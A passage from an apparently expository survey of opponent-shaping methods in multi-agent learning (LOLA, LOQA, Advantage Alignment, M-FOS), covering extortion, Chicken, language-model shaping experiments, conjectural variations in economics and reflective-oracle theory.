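Suppose that cooperating now loses player 1 one point and gains player 2 two, so A¹ₜ = −1 and A²ₜ = 2. With β = 0.3 and γ = 0.9, the values used for the prisoner's dilemma, βγ is 0.27. If player 1's past advantages add up to 3, the modified advantage is −1 + 0.27 × 3 × 2 = 0.62, and player 1 becomes more likely to cooperate. If they add up to −3, the modified advantage is −2.62, and player 1 becomes less likely to cooperate. Rewarding player 2 after good treatment gives player 2 a reason to treat player 1 well, as in tit-for-tat. The update needs no second derivatives, and a programmer can add it to PPO by changing one quantity.

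Duque and colleagues present LOQA and LOLA as special cases of their method. For LOQA this is true except for one factor, which shrinks the effect of actions that player 2 was almost certain to take anyway. For LOLA, their proof and the resulting formula use the wrong term. The proof expands the product of ∇₁∇₂V₁ and ∇₂V₂, where V is a player's expected reward. This is LookAhead's anticipation term, which the 2017 form of LOLA leaves out. LOLA's shaping term is the same product with the two players' values swapped. Expanding it by the same steps would also give products of the two players' advantages, so the connection is still plausible.

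They also state that the method preserves Nash equilibria, since all advantages are zero there. This would set it apart from LOLA, which leaves the stable fixed points of the Tandem game. The claim holds when nobody randomizes, as in permanent mutual defection. But the proof averages each advantage over the other player's choices, while the formula uses the advantage of the pair of moves the players actually made. In repeated Chicken, it is an equilibrium for both drivers to go straight with a small, fixed probability in each round. After a round in which the other driver swerved, a driver's past advantage is positive, so the shaping term makes that driver swerve more often. After a round in which the other went straight, the term makes the driver swerve less often. The term is therefore not zero, and the players leave the equilibrium.

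### Larger games and an economic simulation

Duque and colleagues trained their agents on a bargaining game in which both sides name a claim between 0 and 5 for each item. PPO learners claimed as much of every item as they could. PPO learners rewarded for the pair's total reward cooperated with each other, but ordinary PPO learners exploited them. Advantage Alignment agents left each item to whoever valued it more and resisted exploitation by a player that always claims the maximum. Training was unstable, so the reported scores come from the best point in each run.

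A harder test was Commons Harvest, in which seven agents see only their surroundings, as raw pixels, and gather apples that stop regrowing if a patch is picked bare. The best Advantage Alignment agent scored 1.63 on a scale where a random agent scores 0 and a trained exploiter scores 1, and the next best method scored 0.94. Each score is from the best of 10 training runs, so the scores don't show how reliably the methods work.

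The value of β changed what the agents learned. At β = 0.5, most runs ended in greedy picking. At β = 1, each agent guarded a patch and picked in moderation, and this policy scored best against exploiters. At β = 2, the agents rotated among patches and preserved the apples best, but exploiters took advantage of them. Although β describes the other players in the derivation, in these experiments it acts more like a setting for the agent's own generosity.

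Advantage Alignment is the method that researchers carry over to new settings, because it takes little compute. *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025) applies it to language models. Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025), in *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, instead extend the approach of M-FOS and SHAPER, arguing that existing shaping methods don't fit language models.

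The newest application is to climate investment. *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (Duque, Ciuca and colleagues, 2026) uses InvestESG, a simulated economy with five companies and three investors over 100 years. Each company decides how much of its capital to spend on mitigation, which makes damaging weather less likely for everyone, and investors decide which companies to fund. With more than two players, the formula replaces A²ₜ with the sum of the other players' advantages.

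The original simulation turned out not to be a social dilemma. Even investors who cared almost only about companies' environmental scores barely changed the outcome. Duque and colleagues then multiplied the effect of mitigation on climate risk by 70, after which investors' environmental concern raised total wealth. In that version, Advantage Alignment agents ended with more total wealth than any of the PPO agents, including those with environmental incentives, and reached the same climate risk with much less spending on mitigation.

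Making mitigation 70 times as effective limits what a policymaker can learn from the study. InvestESG's designers calibrated it so that holding warming to 1.5°C takes 2.3 trillion dollars of mitigation a year. With the 70-fold increase, the same reduction in risk would cost about 33 billion. The study shows that shaping can work among eight agents with different roles, in an economy where mitigation is far cheaper than InvestESG's designers thought realistic.

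### Does stopping at the first order cost anything?

All of these methods stop at a first-order model of the other agent. POLA models the other player as taking a naive learning step, and only improves how the size of that step is measured. LOQA and Advantage Alignment model it as acting on its own action values without trying to influence anyone. But the agents trained mainly against copies of themselves, so their partners were shapers too. *Proximal Learning With Opponent-Learning Awareness* acknowledges that POLA is not consistent in COLA's sense, and leaves a version of COLA that doesn't depend on parameterization to future work.

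LOQA's model can wrongly predict that a tit-for-tat player will forgive a defection. Suppose both players use tit-for-tat and player 1 defects once by accident. If player 2 retaliates, the two take turns exploiting each other, and player 2's discounted total is −36.7. If player 2 forgives the defection, both cooperate from then on and its total is −25. From these values, LOQA's formula puts the odds of forgiveness above 100,000 to 1, but a tit-for-tat player always retaliates. The model therefore leaves out the retaliation that sustains cooperation. Real episodes partly make up for this, because player 1's own advantages reflect the retaliation it meets in play.

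The mistake seems to lower scores only slightly in the games tested. POLA pairs came close to the maximum in the Coin Game and LOQA pairs reached about 85% of it, so a better model of the other agent could add at most about 15% of the maximum. But reciprocity benefits both sides in these games, and LOLA pairs with five parameters already did well in them. The two direct tests of better models, the second-order player of 2017 and COLA, also showed no gain in the prisoner's dilemma, but both used small policies and exact gradients.

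Using a first-order model led to bad outcomes in the Tandem game and in Chicken, but the experiments with POLA, LOQA and Advantage Alignment include neither game. They also don't compare any of the three methods with a second-order version of itself.

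## When do these agents cooperate, and when do they exploit?

The neural-network experiments mostly used games in which reciprocity benefits both players, and two shapers usually cooperate in them. But a shaper usually earns more than a naive learner it plays against. In the iterated prisoner's dilemma, for example, LOLA scored −1.28 and the naive learner −1.54. In the Tandem game, two shapers both do worse than two naive learners would.

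The same update rule can produce mutual cooperation, mutual harm, or exploitation of a naive learner, because it only reduces the shaper's own loss. Whether the other player benefits depends on how the shaper can influence it. In the prisoner's dilemma, a shaper can reward the other player's cooperation, so two shapers both gain. Two shapers in the Tandem game hurt each other because each pedals harder to make the other ease off. A naive learner doesn't try to shape its opponent, so a shaper need only offer it enough reward to keep it cooperating.

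### Extortion

In 2012 William Press and Freeman Dyson proved that one player in the iterated prisoner's dilemma can fix the ratio in which the two players share the gains from cooperation, whatever the other does. They called a strategy extortionate if it fixes this ratio in the player's own favour. Their proof covers infinitely repeated games without discounting, but an example of such a strategy also works with the usual payoffs and discount factor of 0.96.

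Suppose the extortioner defects in the first round and after every defection by the other player. After the other cooperates, it cooperates with probability 0.744. Let c be the discounted share of rounds in which the other cooperates. The extortioner then cooperates in a share of 0.96 × 0.744 × c, or about 0.714c. Each act of cooperation costs the player who cooperates one point and gives the other two, starting from −2 each, so the average rewards are

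other player: −2 − c + 2(0.714c) = −2 + 0.43c

extortioner: −2 + 2c − 0.714c = −2 + 1.29c

For every value of c, the extortioner gains three times as much over mutual defection as the other player does. The other player still does best by always cooperating, which gives it −1.57 and the extortioner −0.71. A naive learner that follows its own gradient against this policy therefore raises the extortioner's payoff as it learns. M-FOS earned −0.71 against an opponent that saw each policy in advance, which fits this three-to-one split of the gains.

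The less often an extortioner reciprocates, the less the other player gains from cooperating, and when the probability of reciprocating falls to about 0.52, the other player gains nothing. The extortioner then earns −0.5, the most it can earn while the other player gets at least −2, the reward for mutual defection. An opponent that scores below −2 is therefore losing to a policy that changes faster than the opponent can learn, rather than to extortion.

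The extorted player can also refuse by defecting permanently. It then loses 0.43 points per round, while the extortioner loses 1.29. Press and Dyson compared this to the Ultimatum game, since a player who understands the situation can hold out for a better share, while one that merely adjusts towards a higher score gives in. Two extortioners playing each other both earn −2, because each waits for the other to cooperate first.

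### Players who can predict each other's moves

LOLA uses access to the other player's parameters to predict how that player will learn. In Hutter's (2021) *Learning in two-player games between transparent opponents*, players also use this access to choose their moves. They play a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, so they have no past moves to reciprocate, but each can predict what the other will do against it and respond to that prediction.

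Prediction creates its own regress, because each player is predicting a player who is predicting them. Hutter ends it by requiring each player to choose without predicting with a probability of at least 1 in 1,000. A policy consists of four probabilities: of predicting the other player, of cooperating without a prediction, and of cooperating after a prediction of cooperation or of defection. Mutual cooperation gives each player 30 and mutual defection gives each 10, while a lone defector gets 40 and the cooperator gets nothing. Players update their policies after every round, using exact LOLA or Stable Opponent Shaping (SOS).

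Naive learners always ended in mutual defection. LOLA pairs did too when their look-ahead rate was far below the true learning rate. When it was about three times the true rate, they cooperated almost every time. At much higher rates, cooperation was less reliable but still the most common outcome.

Hutter also started pairs close to a reciprocal policy, which cooperates 95% of the time after predicting cooperation and 5% of the time after predicting defection. Naive pairs cooperated for a few hundred steps before their cooperation decayed. Against a reciprocating partner, a player gains slightly by cooperating unconditionally, because this prevents chains of retaliation after an accidental defection. But unconditional cooperation also removes the partner's reason to cooperate. LOLA pairs kept cooperating for all 1,000 steps, since the shaping term accounts for this effect on the partner's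 incentive.

Looking further ahead than the other player brought no advantage in this game. When LOLA players with look-ahead rates of 1 and 3 met, they scored 29.6 and 29.4. In some pairs, one player's final policy defected fairly often when it chose without predicting, while the other's cooperated more unconditionally, but the higher-scoring player scored only about half a point more.

### Chicken

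In Chicken, each driver prefers that the other swerve. Hutter kept the same payoffs, except that each player loses 30 if both defect and crash. When two naive learners play this game, one learns to drive straight and the other to swerve, for an average of 20. Small differences in their starting parameters determine which one swerves.

With LOLA, the look-ahead rate determined which player won. The table shows the left-hand player's average final payoff when every player's true learning rate was 1.

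| Look-ahead rate | Against 1 | Against 3 | Against 10 | Against 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22.5 | 9.8 | 40.0 | 39.6 |
| 3 | 33.0 | 21.2 | 39.4 | 38.8 |
| 10 | 0.0 | 1.0 | 19.9 | 9.8 |
| 30 | 0.4 | 1.2 | 29.4 | 19.7 |

A player with rate 3 beat players with every other rate, and a player with rate 10 lost to one with rate 1 almost every time. Hutter suggests that a very high rate extrapolates the other player's current gradient too far. Rate 3 helps little when both players use it, since they averaged 21.2, barely more than naive learners and well below the 30 each they would earn if both swerved. SOS players with rate 3 also beat those with rate 1 by moving towards driving straight unconditionally, which forced the other player to swerve.

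In their appendix, Willi and colleagues test a version of Chicken in which two drivers who swerve score zero, a lone swerver loses one point to the other driver, and both drivers lose 100 in a crash. At a high look-ahead rate, Taylor LOLA and SOS pairs crashed, while pairs using exact LOLA, higher-order LOLA, COLA or competitive gradient descent swerved. This was the only one of their games in which exact and Taylor LOLA behaved differently.

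Taylor LOLA fails in the chicken game because it overestimates how much the other driver's next update will raise its probability of swerving. Suppose each driver swerves with probability 0.5 and the look-ahead rate is 0.5, apparently the high rate in the experiment. Taylor LOLA extends the other driver's slope in a straight line, which amounts to forecasting that its probability of swerving will rise by 1.53, to an impossible 2.03. Driving straight looks safe against such an opponent. The driver's own gradient favours swerving with a strength of about 12, but the anticipation and shaping terms favour driving straight with strengths of 38 and 40. One step makes both drivers almost certain to drive straight, and the slopes there are so flat that neither recovers. Exact LOLA forecasts a probability of 0.998, and its first step lowers the driver's own probability of swerving only from 0.50 to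 0.43.

The alignment criterion in SOS doesn't help here because it limits the shaping term only when that term opposes the LookAhead gradient, and LookAhead also favours driving straight. Hutter likewise found that Taylor versions of LOLA and SOS crashed at high look-ahead rates, while the exact versions did not.

Better mutual models don't explain who swerves either. At a look-ahead rate of 0.5, the consistency loss was 0.03 for COLA, 475 for SOS, 643 for LOLA and 4,320 for fourth-order LOLA. Of these, only SOS pairs crashed, so the crash is mostly due to the approximation. Agents still compete over who gives way in the exact version, as the table shows.

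### Adding the other player's loss

A simpler way to avoid such contests is to give the agents different aims. In *Preference-based opponent shaping in differentiable games*, player 1 minimizes L₁ + c₁L₂ instead of its own loss L₁. If the preference parameter c₁ is positive, player 1 also tries to lower player 2's loss, and if it is negative, player 1 tries to raise it. Both players then apply SOS to the modified losses.

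In the Tandem game, the derivative of player 1's modified loss with respect to x is 2(1 + c₁)(x + y) − 2, which is zero at x + y = 1/(1 + c₁). If both players set c = 1, both derivatives are zero at x + y = 0.5, where the average loss is −0.25, compared with 0 at the stable fixed points. Each player pedals less because its modified loss includes the other's loss.

The players also learn their preference parameters, but much more slowly than their policies. Each player estimates from past changes how much the other's parameter moves when its own does, and assumes that this ratio will hold. Once the policies have settled, the rule raises both parameters until c₁c₂ = 1. One player's modified loss is then a multiple of the other's, so the two have the same aim.

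Pairs of such players did well in several games. In a Stag Hunt where each player gains 4 if both hunt the stag and a player who hunts it alone loses 10, they averaged 3.99 each, while LOLA, SOS and competitive gradient descent pairs averaged 0.90. In the Ultimatum game, they split $10 into $5.66 and $4.33, compared with about $7 and $3 for LOLA pairs. They matched LOLA in the iterated prisoner's dilemma. Across 5,000 random games with two actions per player, their combined reward averaged 2.84, compared with 2.59 for LOLA pairs and a benchmark of 3.50 for the best equilibrium.

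The evidence is weaker when only one player has changed its aims. A LOLA player exploits the preference-based player in the Tandem game because goodwill lowers the sum at which a player comes to rest, and in unequal pairs the player with the lower resting sum keeps yielding. Against a player using competitive gradient descent in the prisoner's dilemma, the preference parameter turned negative and the result was worse than cooperation. In the Stag Hunt, the parameter turned negative against all three older methods, and both players got the safe payoff of 1.

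*Preference-based opponent shaping in differentiable games* attributes these failures to opponents whose preferences never change, which leaves the method nothing to learn from. The published formula may worsen the problem because it sets the estimated ratio to 1 when the recorded changes are tiny, so the method would treat a purely selfish opponent as if it returned every favour. The method also needs the opponent's loss function and gradients.

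### Shaping a language model

Garcia Segura and colleagues tested whether a language model can shape another as it learns. Both players were gemma-2-2b-it, an open model with about two billion parameters, and chose each move by producing a single token, such as "C" or "D". The naive model saw the rules and the last round, and trained with PPO after every episode of 20 rounds. The shaper also saw a running count of all earlier outcomes and trained only after five episodes, on its total reward across them. It never saw the other model's parameters.

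In the prisoner's dilemma, each player got 3 if both cooperated and 1 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector got 4 and the cooperator got 0. In Chicken, each player got 2 if both swerved and −5 if they crashed. If only one swerved, that player got 1 and the other got 3. The table shows average payoffs per round after training, over five training runs, or ten for the naive pairs in Chicken.

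| Game | Two naive models | Shaper | Naive model facing the shaper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 1.00 and 1.00 | 3.96 | 0.10 |
| Matching pennies | −0.03 and 0.03 | 0.99 | −0.99 |
| Chicken | 2.00 and 2.00 | 2.98 | 1.01 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, the shaped model earned 0.90 less per round than it did against another naive model, and it could have guaranteed itself 1 by always defecting. This goes beyond extortion. With these payoffs, a shaper that left its opponent with at least 1 could earn at most 3.67. According to Garcia Segura and colleagues, the shaper first cut its cooperation sharply, then held it steady for a while to keep the other model cooperating, and finally almost stopped cooperating. In matching pennies, the naive model became almost perfectly predictable, although random play would have guaranteed it an average of zero. In Chicken, naive pairs ended with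 one driver on 3 and the other on 1, so shaping won the shaper the better role every time.

The extra information in the shaper's prompt doesn't explain the shaper's success. When Garcia Segura and colleagues gave one of two naive models a count of outcomes within each episode, the results in the prisoner's dilemma and matching pennies didn't change. In Chicken the better-informed model seemed to gain an advantage, but the advantage reversed when changing the move labels gave its opponent a different starting policy. The shaper also exploited naive models that initially cooperated with a probability of roughly 0.75, 0.5 or 0.25.

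With the same method, but with mutual cooperation paying the shaper 6 instead of 3, both models cooperated, and the naive one earned 2.86 instead of the 1.00 it got with a naive partner. In the Stag Hunt, where both models already preferred the same outcome, each earned 3.96 with a shaper present, compared with 1.30 for two naive models. Rewarding the shaper with the sum of both payoffs backfired, because the shaper cooperated while the other model defected, much as the preference-based player gives way to LOLA in the Tandem game.

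These experiments used one small model, games with two moves and no conversation between the players. Garcia Segura and colleagues also tuned the shaper's training settings for each game and opponent, while the naive model's settings stayed nearly fixed. They measured the payoffs right after joint training, so we don't know how long the naive model would keep cooperating if it continued to learn against a shaper that almost always defects.

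### What protects a learner

Foerster and colleagues expected that other agents could exploit LOLA unless it is an equilibrium strategy. In the iterated prisoner's dilemma, only M-FOS with a genetic algorithm has made a large gain against LOLA, and that result is still unconfirmed. Other shapers beat LOLA in matching pennies and Chicken, and Hutter found that a LOLA player can lose at Chicken to another LOLA player whose only advantage is a better look-ahead rate.

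LOLA's safety in the prisoner's dilemma probably comes from the tit-for-tat policy it learns. A tit-for-tat player whose opponent cooperates in a discounted share c of the rounds earns −2.04 + 1.04c, and the opponent earns −1.92 + 0.92c. The opponent can push the tit-for-tat player at most 0.04 below the payoff for mutual defection, and doing so lowers its own reward. No such policy exists in matching pennies or Chicken, because a player can't reward the other for making a concession that both would welcome.

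A player that never changes its policy can't be shaped, but it also can't adapt to a new partner. Learning faster may help against M-FOS, whose advantage comes partly from changing its policy quickly. Hiding one's parameters doesn't stop LOLA, which can estimate them from play with some loss of accuracy. It doesn't stop M-FOS trained on past play or the language-model shaper either, because neither uses the parameters. But M-FOS and the language-model shaper need to train against the learner, or a similar one, over many learning runs.

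Some safeguards make a learner easier to exploit. Hutter compared LOLA and SOS responders in the Ultimatum game, where the responder accepts or rejects a proposed split. A LOLA responder with a high enough look-ahead rate learns to reject unfair offers in some situations, because the threat of rejection gives the proposer a reason to be fair. An SOS responder never does. Its ordinary gradient always favours accepting, and with a single parameter, the alignment criterion that keeps SOS from being arrogant also stops the shaping term from reversing that direction.

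### A route to cooperation or a tool for exploitation

The evidence that shaping leads to cooperation comes mostly from pairs of shapers. LOLA, M-FOS with a suitable training schedule, POLA and Advantage Alignment all learned to cooperate with copies of themselves in games where naive learners hurt each other. Even one-sided shaping can help the other player. In the 2017 LOLA results, a naive learner earned −1.54 against LOLA, compared with −1.99 against another naive learner. Both language models in the Stag Hunt also gained from the presence of a shaper.

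The case for seeing opponent shaping as a tool for exploitation rests on pairs in which a shaper plays a naive learner, and it gets stronger as shapers look further ahead. M-FOS and the language-model shaper left the naive learner worse off than permanent defection would have. Garcia Segura and colleagues warn that agents which keep learning from their interactions could be exploited by opponents with no access to their internals, but suggest that the same method could also steer such agents towards outcomes that benefit everyone.

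The two sets of results don't contradict each other, because they come from different pairings. But in most of the cooperative results, one research team trained both players with the same method. Outside the laboratory, separate owners would choose their agents' learning rules, and Hutter treats that choice as a game. With the 2017 payoffs, LOLA does better than naive learning whatever the other owner picks, and if both owners pick LOLA, their agents cooperate. In the Tandem game, Hutter found that LOLA does better than SOS whichever of the two the other owner picks, but if both owners pick LOLA, they end up worse off than if both had picked SOS.

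## Do economics and the theory of idealized agents solve the same problem?

Economists ran into the regress of mutual anticipation decades before machine-learning researchers did. A firm deciding how much to produce has to guess how its rival will react, while the rival is guessing the same thing about the firm. A separate theory covers idealized agents that have unlimited computing power and learn about each other by Bayesian reasoning. In both theories, as in COLA's consistency equations, a solution requires players to predict each other correctly. But COLA's players predict a learning step, firms predict a change in output, and the Bayesian agents predict all of each other's future actions.

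### Firms that guess how a rival will react

In Cournot's model of a duopoly, a market with two sellers, each firm chooses its most profitable output while treating the other's output as fixed, much as a naive learner does. Conjectural-variations models, which go back to Bowley in 1924, give each firm a conjecture r, the amount it expects its rival's output to change for each extra unit of its own. Almost any pair of outputs is an equilibrium for some conjecture, so the model predicts little unless something determines r. Bresnahan (1981), in *Duopoly models with consistent conjectures*, proposed that r must equal the rival's true reaction.

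Holt (1982), in *An Experimental Test of the Consistent-Conjectures Hypothesis*, gives an example that we can work through by hand. Two firms sell the same product at no cost, and the price is 12 − ½(x₁ + x₂), where x₁ and x₂ are their outputs. Given firm 1's conjecture, its profit is highest at

x₁ = (24 − x₂)/(2 + r).

So if firm 2 produces one more unit, firm 1 produces 1/(2 + r) fewer. If both firms hold the same conjecture, that conjecture is correct when r = −1/(2 + r), whose only solution is r = −1.

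The regress appears when the firms correct their conjectures one step at a time. If each firm expects no reaction from the other, each actually cuts its output by half a unit for every extra unit the other produces. If both learn this and adopt the conjecture r = −½, their true reactions become −⅔, and so on.

| Conjecture r | Actual reaction | Output per firm | Price | Profit per firm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
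| 0 (Cournot) | −1/2 | 8 | 4 | 32 |
| −1/2 | −2/3 | 9.6 | 2.4 | 23.0 |
| −2/3 | −3/4 | 10.3 | 1.7 | 17.6 |
| −1 (consistent) | −1 | 12 | 0 | 0 |

Each firm expects the other to produce less when it produces more, so both produce too much, just as the riders in the Tandem game pedal too hard. Every improvement in the firms' models of each other lowers their profits, and with correct models they earn nothing. If they colluded, they would produce 6 units each and earn 36. The last row shows only one of many equilibria, since any two outputs that add up to 24 satisfy the consistency condition.

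### LOLA as a conjecture

In 2019, Chasnov, Fiez and Ratliff, in *Opponent Anticipation via Conjectural Variations*, showed that several of the learning rules in this field correspond to different conjectures. Player 1 holds a conjecture ξ, which gives player 2's parameters as a function of its own, and follows the gradient

∇₁L₁ + (∇₁ξ)∇₂L₁.

If player 1 expects no response, the rule is naive learning. If it expects player 2 to take a naive gradient step, the second part is the shaping term, and the rule is the 2017 form of LOLA. LookAhead assumes that the other player will move by a fixed amount whatever player 1 does, and Stable Opponent Shaping mixes the LOLA and LookAhead conjectures. A new rule follows from assuming that the other player immediately plays its best reply.

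LOLA's arrogant outcome in the Tandem game can be seen as a conjectural equilibrium. At α = 0.1, the 2017 form of LOLA assumes that the other rider eases off by 0.2 for each extra unit of pedalling, and learning settles at x + y = 1.25. Neither rider could do better if that conjecture were true. Chasnov and colleagues' equilibrium concept doesn't require conjectures to be true, so it corresponds to Bowley's version of the theory. COLA adds Bresnahan's requirement that they be true, but applies it to learning steps.

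Applying the requirement to the players' choices themselves gives a different answer in the Tandem game. If a rider expects any fixed reaction short of full cancellation, its best reply to one more unit of pedalling by the other is to pedal one unit less. The only correct conjecture is therefore r = −1. But a rider who believes that the other will cancel any extra effort always wants to pedal harder, so it has no best choice and there is no equilibrium. COLA's equations do have solutions in this game because the look-ahead rate α limits how far the other rider moves in one step. As α grows, the influence that each rider expects under their shared rule approaches −1, and the sum of their efforts at the solution grows without limit.

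Calderone and colleagues worked out the theory for quadratic costs and linear conjectures. If each player controls one number, repeated correction replaces r by a ratio of two linear expressions in r. This map usually has two fixed points, one that attracts the players and one that repels them. The HOLA recursion in the Tandem game contains a squared term instead, and it can cycle or become chaotic. When players control several numbers, an eigenvalue calculation gives the candidate fixed points. Two players with five numbers each can have up to 252 candidates, but if the eigenvalues all differ in magnitude, repeated correction settles on only one. One still has to check that each player's cost is at a minimum there. If the relevant eigenvalues are complex, the conjectures oscillate without settling.

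### Objections and experiments

*Conjectural Variations and Evolutionary Stability* (Müller and Normann, 2005) reviews two objections to conjectural variations. Daughety called the conjecture ad hoc because no model explains where it comes from. Makowski found that one could not derive it from rationality alone. In a market where both firms choose once and simultaneously, neither can react to the other. This problem resembles Letcher's complaint that LOLA expects the other player to respond to parameters it hasn't yet seen. Some economists therefore treat the conjecture as shorthand for a repeated game. Cabral showed that in linear markets some conjecture always reproduces the firms' best equilibrium under threat of punishment, though this explains the outputs but not the conjecture itself.

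A third objection is that consistency may rule out nothing. *Consistent Conjectures Equilibria* (1988) proves that every outcome satisfies Bresnahan's more general 1983 definition. Doubts have persisted, and the economists Menezes and Quiggin quote Reiss and Wolak's judgement that, outside a few special cases, the estimated conjecture has no satisfactory economic interpretation.

Holt tested the theory in a laboratory experiment with 24 paid students, who played the duopoly described above in 12 pairs. Including a fixed 45 cents per round, each player earned 45 cents at the consistent outcome, 77 at the Cournot outcome and 81 under collusion. The pairs played 13 rounds, and 16 students then played again with new partners. The consistent conjecture predicts a total output of 24, but the average in the final round was between 14 and 16, close to the Cournot total of 16, and no pair ended above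 21. Earlier price-setting experiments had looked more favourable to the theory, with an average price of 19.5 against a consistent prediction of 19.2, but the Cournot-style prediction there was 17 or 18, too close to tell the theories apart.

Müller and Normann explain where conjectures come from by evolution. In their model, firms hold arbitrary conjectures and choose outputs rationally given them, and the conjectures that earn higher profits spread. The only stable conjecture is Bresnahan's. For example, suppose the goods are imperfect substitutes, so that each firm's price is 12 minus its own output and half of the other's. Two Cournot firms earn 23.04 each. If one of them switches to r = −0.25, which is the true reaction of a Cournot rival, it earns 23.14 and the rival earns 22.22. Once both hold the consistent conjecture, about −0.27, they earn 22.28 each. A firm therefore gains by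 adopting a correct model of its rival, but when both firms have one, both earn less than if neither did.

The argument assumes that firms know each other's conjectures when they compete. It also fails when goods are identical and unit costs constant, as in the market Holt tested. His results therefore count against Bresnahan's original hypothesis more than against the evolutionary version.

### People and adaptive machines

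*Human adaptation to adaptive machines converges to game-theoretic equilibria* (Chasnov, Ratliff and Burden, 2023) reports three experiments, each with 20 people. Each person moved a mouse or finger to make a bar on a screen as short as possible. The bar's height depended on the person's action h and on a hidden action m, which a machine chose to reduce its own cost, ½m² − hm + h².

- In the first experiment, the machine followed the gradient of its cost at seven different speeds. At the slowest speed, people ended near the Nash equilibrium. A fast machine keeps m close to h, its best reply, so a person who changes h also moves m. People exploited this and ended with lower costs than at the Nash equilibrium.
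- In the second, the machine estimated how the person reacted to it, chose its best rule given that estimate, and repeated this as the person adapted. This is the regress carried out in practice. The pairs' rules moved towards the consistent-conjectures equilibrium, which favoured the human, although the shift in their actions was not statistically significant.
- In the third, the machine tried slightly different rules, observed its cost after the person had responded, and adjusted its rule accordingly. It ended close to the best outcome it could possibly get, at the person's expense.

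The second experiment supports consistent conjectures, unlike Holt's, probably because the machine reacted to the person by a fixed rule, which the person could discover by moving. Holt's students faced another student who might or might not respond. The third experiment resembles M-FOS, since the machine learned from the effect of its rules on another learner without knowing that learner's cost. Chasnov and colleagues note that a person could reply by reasoning about the machine's rules in turn, and that this could continue indefinitely. They did not observe this, and suggest limited computation as a reason.

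### The grain of truth

A Bayesian agent starts with a list of hypotheses about the other player, gives each a prior probability, updates these probabilities as it watches the other play, and chooses the plan with the highest expected reward. It needs no shaping term, because if some of its hypotheses describe players that learn, its planning already accounts for how its present moves affect their later behaviour.

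A player's prior has a grain of truth if it gives positive probability to what the other players do. In *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) recall Kalai and Lehrer's 1993 theorem that if every player in a repeated game has a grain of truth, their predictions become accurate and their play approaches a Nash equilibrium. Unlike COLA's players, they don't have to be right about each other at the start. But the equilibrium can be a bad one, such as permanent mutual defection in the iterated prisoner's dilemma.

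The condition is hard to meet. Suppose two players of matching pennies each believe that the other tosses a coin with some fixed bias. Each player's best reply is to track the other's past moves and bet on the more frequent side. Neither is then tossing a coin, so neither player's list contains the other's real policy. We could add the tracking policy to both lists, but the best reply would then change again, possibly to a policy outside the enlarged lists. We need a set of hypotheses that already contains the best replies to itself.

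AIXI, a theoretical agent that considers every environment a computer program could simulate in a certain approximate sense, also fails this test. AIXI is harder to compute than any of these environments, so they don't include a world that contains a second AIXI agent.

### Reflective oracles

In the theory of computation, an oracle is an imaginary device that answers questions no program can answer. A reflective oracle answers questions about programs that can consult the same oracle. Given a program and a number q, it determines whether the program outputs 1 with probability above q.

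The oracle must be allowed to answer at random when the probability is exactly the threshold q, because otherwise some programs would contradict it. Suppose a program asks the oracle whether the program itself will output 1 with probability above ½, then outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. Either answer is wrong if the oracle always gives it. If the oracle instead says yes half the time, the program outputs 1 with probability exactly ½, so a random answer is allowed.

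This is the mixed equilibrium of matching pennies again, and the general proof has the same structure as Nash's. The proof maps each candidate oracle to the oracles that would be right about programs consulting that candidate. Because oracles may answer randomly at ties, this map has a fixed point, which is an oracle that is right about programs that consult it.

*A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (2016) uses such an oracle to build the set of hypotheses that Bayesian agents need. An agent choosing between two actions can find out which has the higher expected reward by asking the oracle a question about the output of a program. If the two actions are equally good, the oracle may answer at random, and either choice is optimal. The best policy is therefore itself a program with access to the oracle, so it belongs to the set of hypotheses that other such agents consider. *Limit-Computable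 Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) extends the construction to agents with any finite number of actions and to an agent that also predicts its own policy.

### Agents that predict themselves

Meulemans and colleagues argue that learning-aware methods such as LOLA, M-FOS and Advantage Alignment often implicitly assume that the other agents are not learning-aware. To remedy this, they propose an embedded agent that, unlike an ordinary Bayesian agent, has beliefs about itself as well as the world outside it. It has beliefs about "universes", each of which describes the agent's own behaviour together with everything else, so it predicts its own actions as well as what it will observe.

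If an agent may be facing a copy of itself, its own choice can be evidence about what the other player will do. In one round of the prisoner's dilemma with the 2017 payoffs, cooperating lowers a player's reward by one point, and the other's cooperation raises it by two. Suppose the agent believes with probability p that the other is an exact copy that will make the same move, and otherwise that the other's move is independent of its own. The other is then more likely to cooperate, by p, if the agent cooperates than if it defects. Cooperating therefore changes the agent's expected reward by 2p − 1, which is positive if p is above ½. Similarity plays the role that reciprocity plays in the iterated game, where cooperating raises an agent's reward once the other's probability of cooperating is about 0.52 higher after the agent cooperates than after it defects.

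Whether this reasoning is sound depends on an old dispute in decision theory. Evidential decision theory recommends the action with the best expected outcome, given that the agent takes it. Causal decision theory counts only what the action brings about, and since the agent's move doesn't cause the copy's move, it recommends defecting. Meulemans and colleagues choose the evidential rule partly because it makes cooperation possible and partly because current language models also predict by conditional probabilities. The first reason would not persuade someone who thinks defection is the rational choice.

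Meulemans and colleagues define two new solution concepts. In a *subjective embedded equilibrium*, each agent's policy is the best reply to its own beliefs, including beliefs about how its behaviour and the others' are connected. In an *embedded equilibrium*, those beliefs match the true connections. They prove that agents with a grain of truth come arbitrarily close to a subjective embedded equilibrium, but reach an embedded equilibrium only under further conditions. The difference matters because agents can test only their predictions about actions they take. Two agents that always cooperate may never find out whether they were right about what would follow a defection.

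To supply the grain of truth, they extend reflective oracles to embedded agents and also construct an alternative called the Reflective Universal Inductor, a predictor that can model universes whose inhabitants use the same predictor. It gives simpler universes more weight, and a universe with two similar agents takes less code to describe than one with two unrelated agents. They prove that the predictor therefore always predicts some connection between its policy and its surroundings. The size of that connection depends on the prior, and cooperation in the example above needs p to exceed ½.

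### Existence, uniqueness and computation

| | Must a solution exist? | Is it unique? | Can one compute it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| COLA's consistency equations | No | No | Approximately, in small games |
| Consistent conjectures | No | Not in general, but quadratic games often have one that attracts | Yes, in quadratic games with linear conjectures |
| Reflective oracles | Yes | No | Only in the limit |

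Of the three, only the oracles are guaranteed to exist, because their answers can be random. The other two conditions require each player's rule to be the best response to the other player's rule, and that response depends on the slope of the other player's rule. Neither condition lets a player randomize between two rules when no single rule fits.

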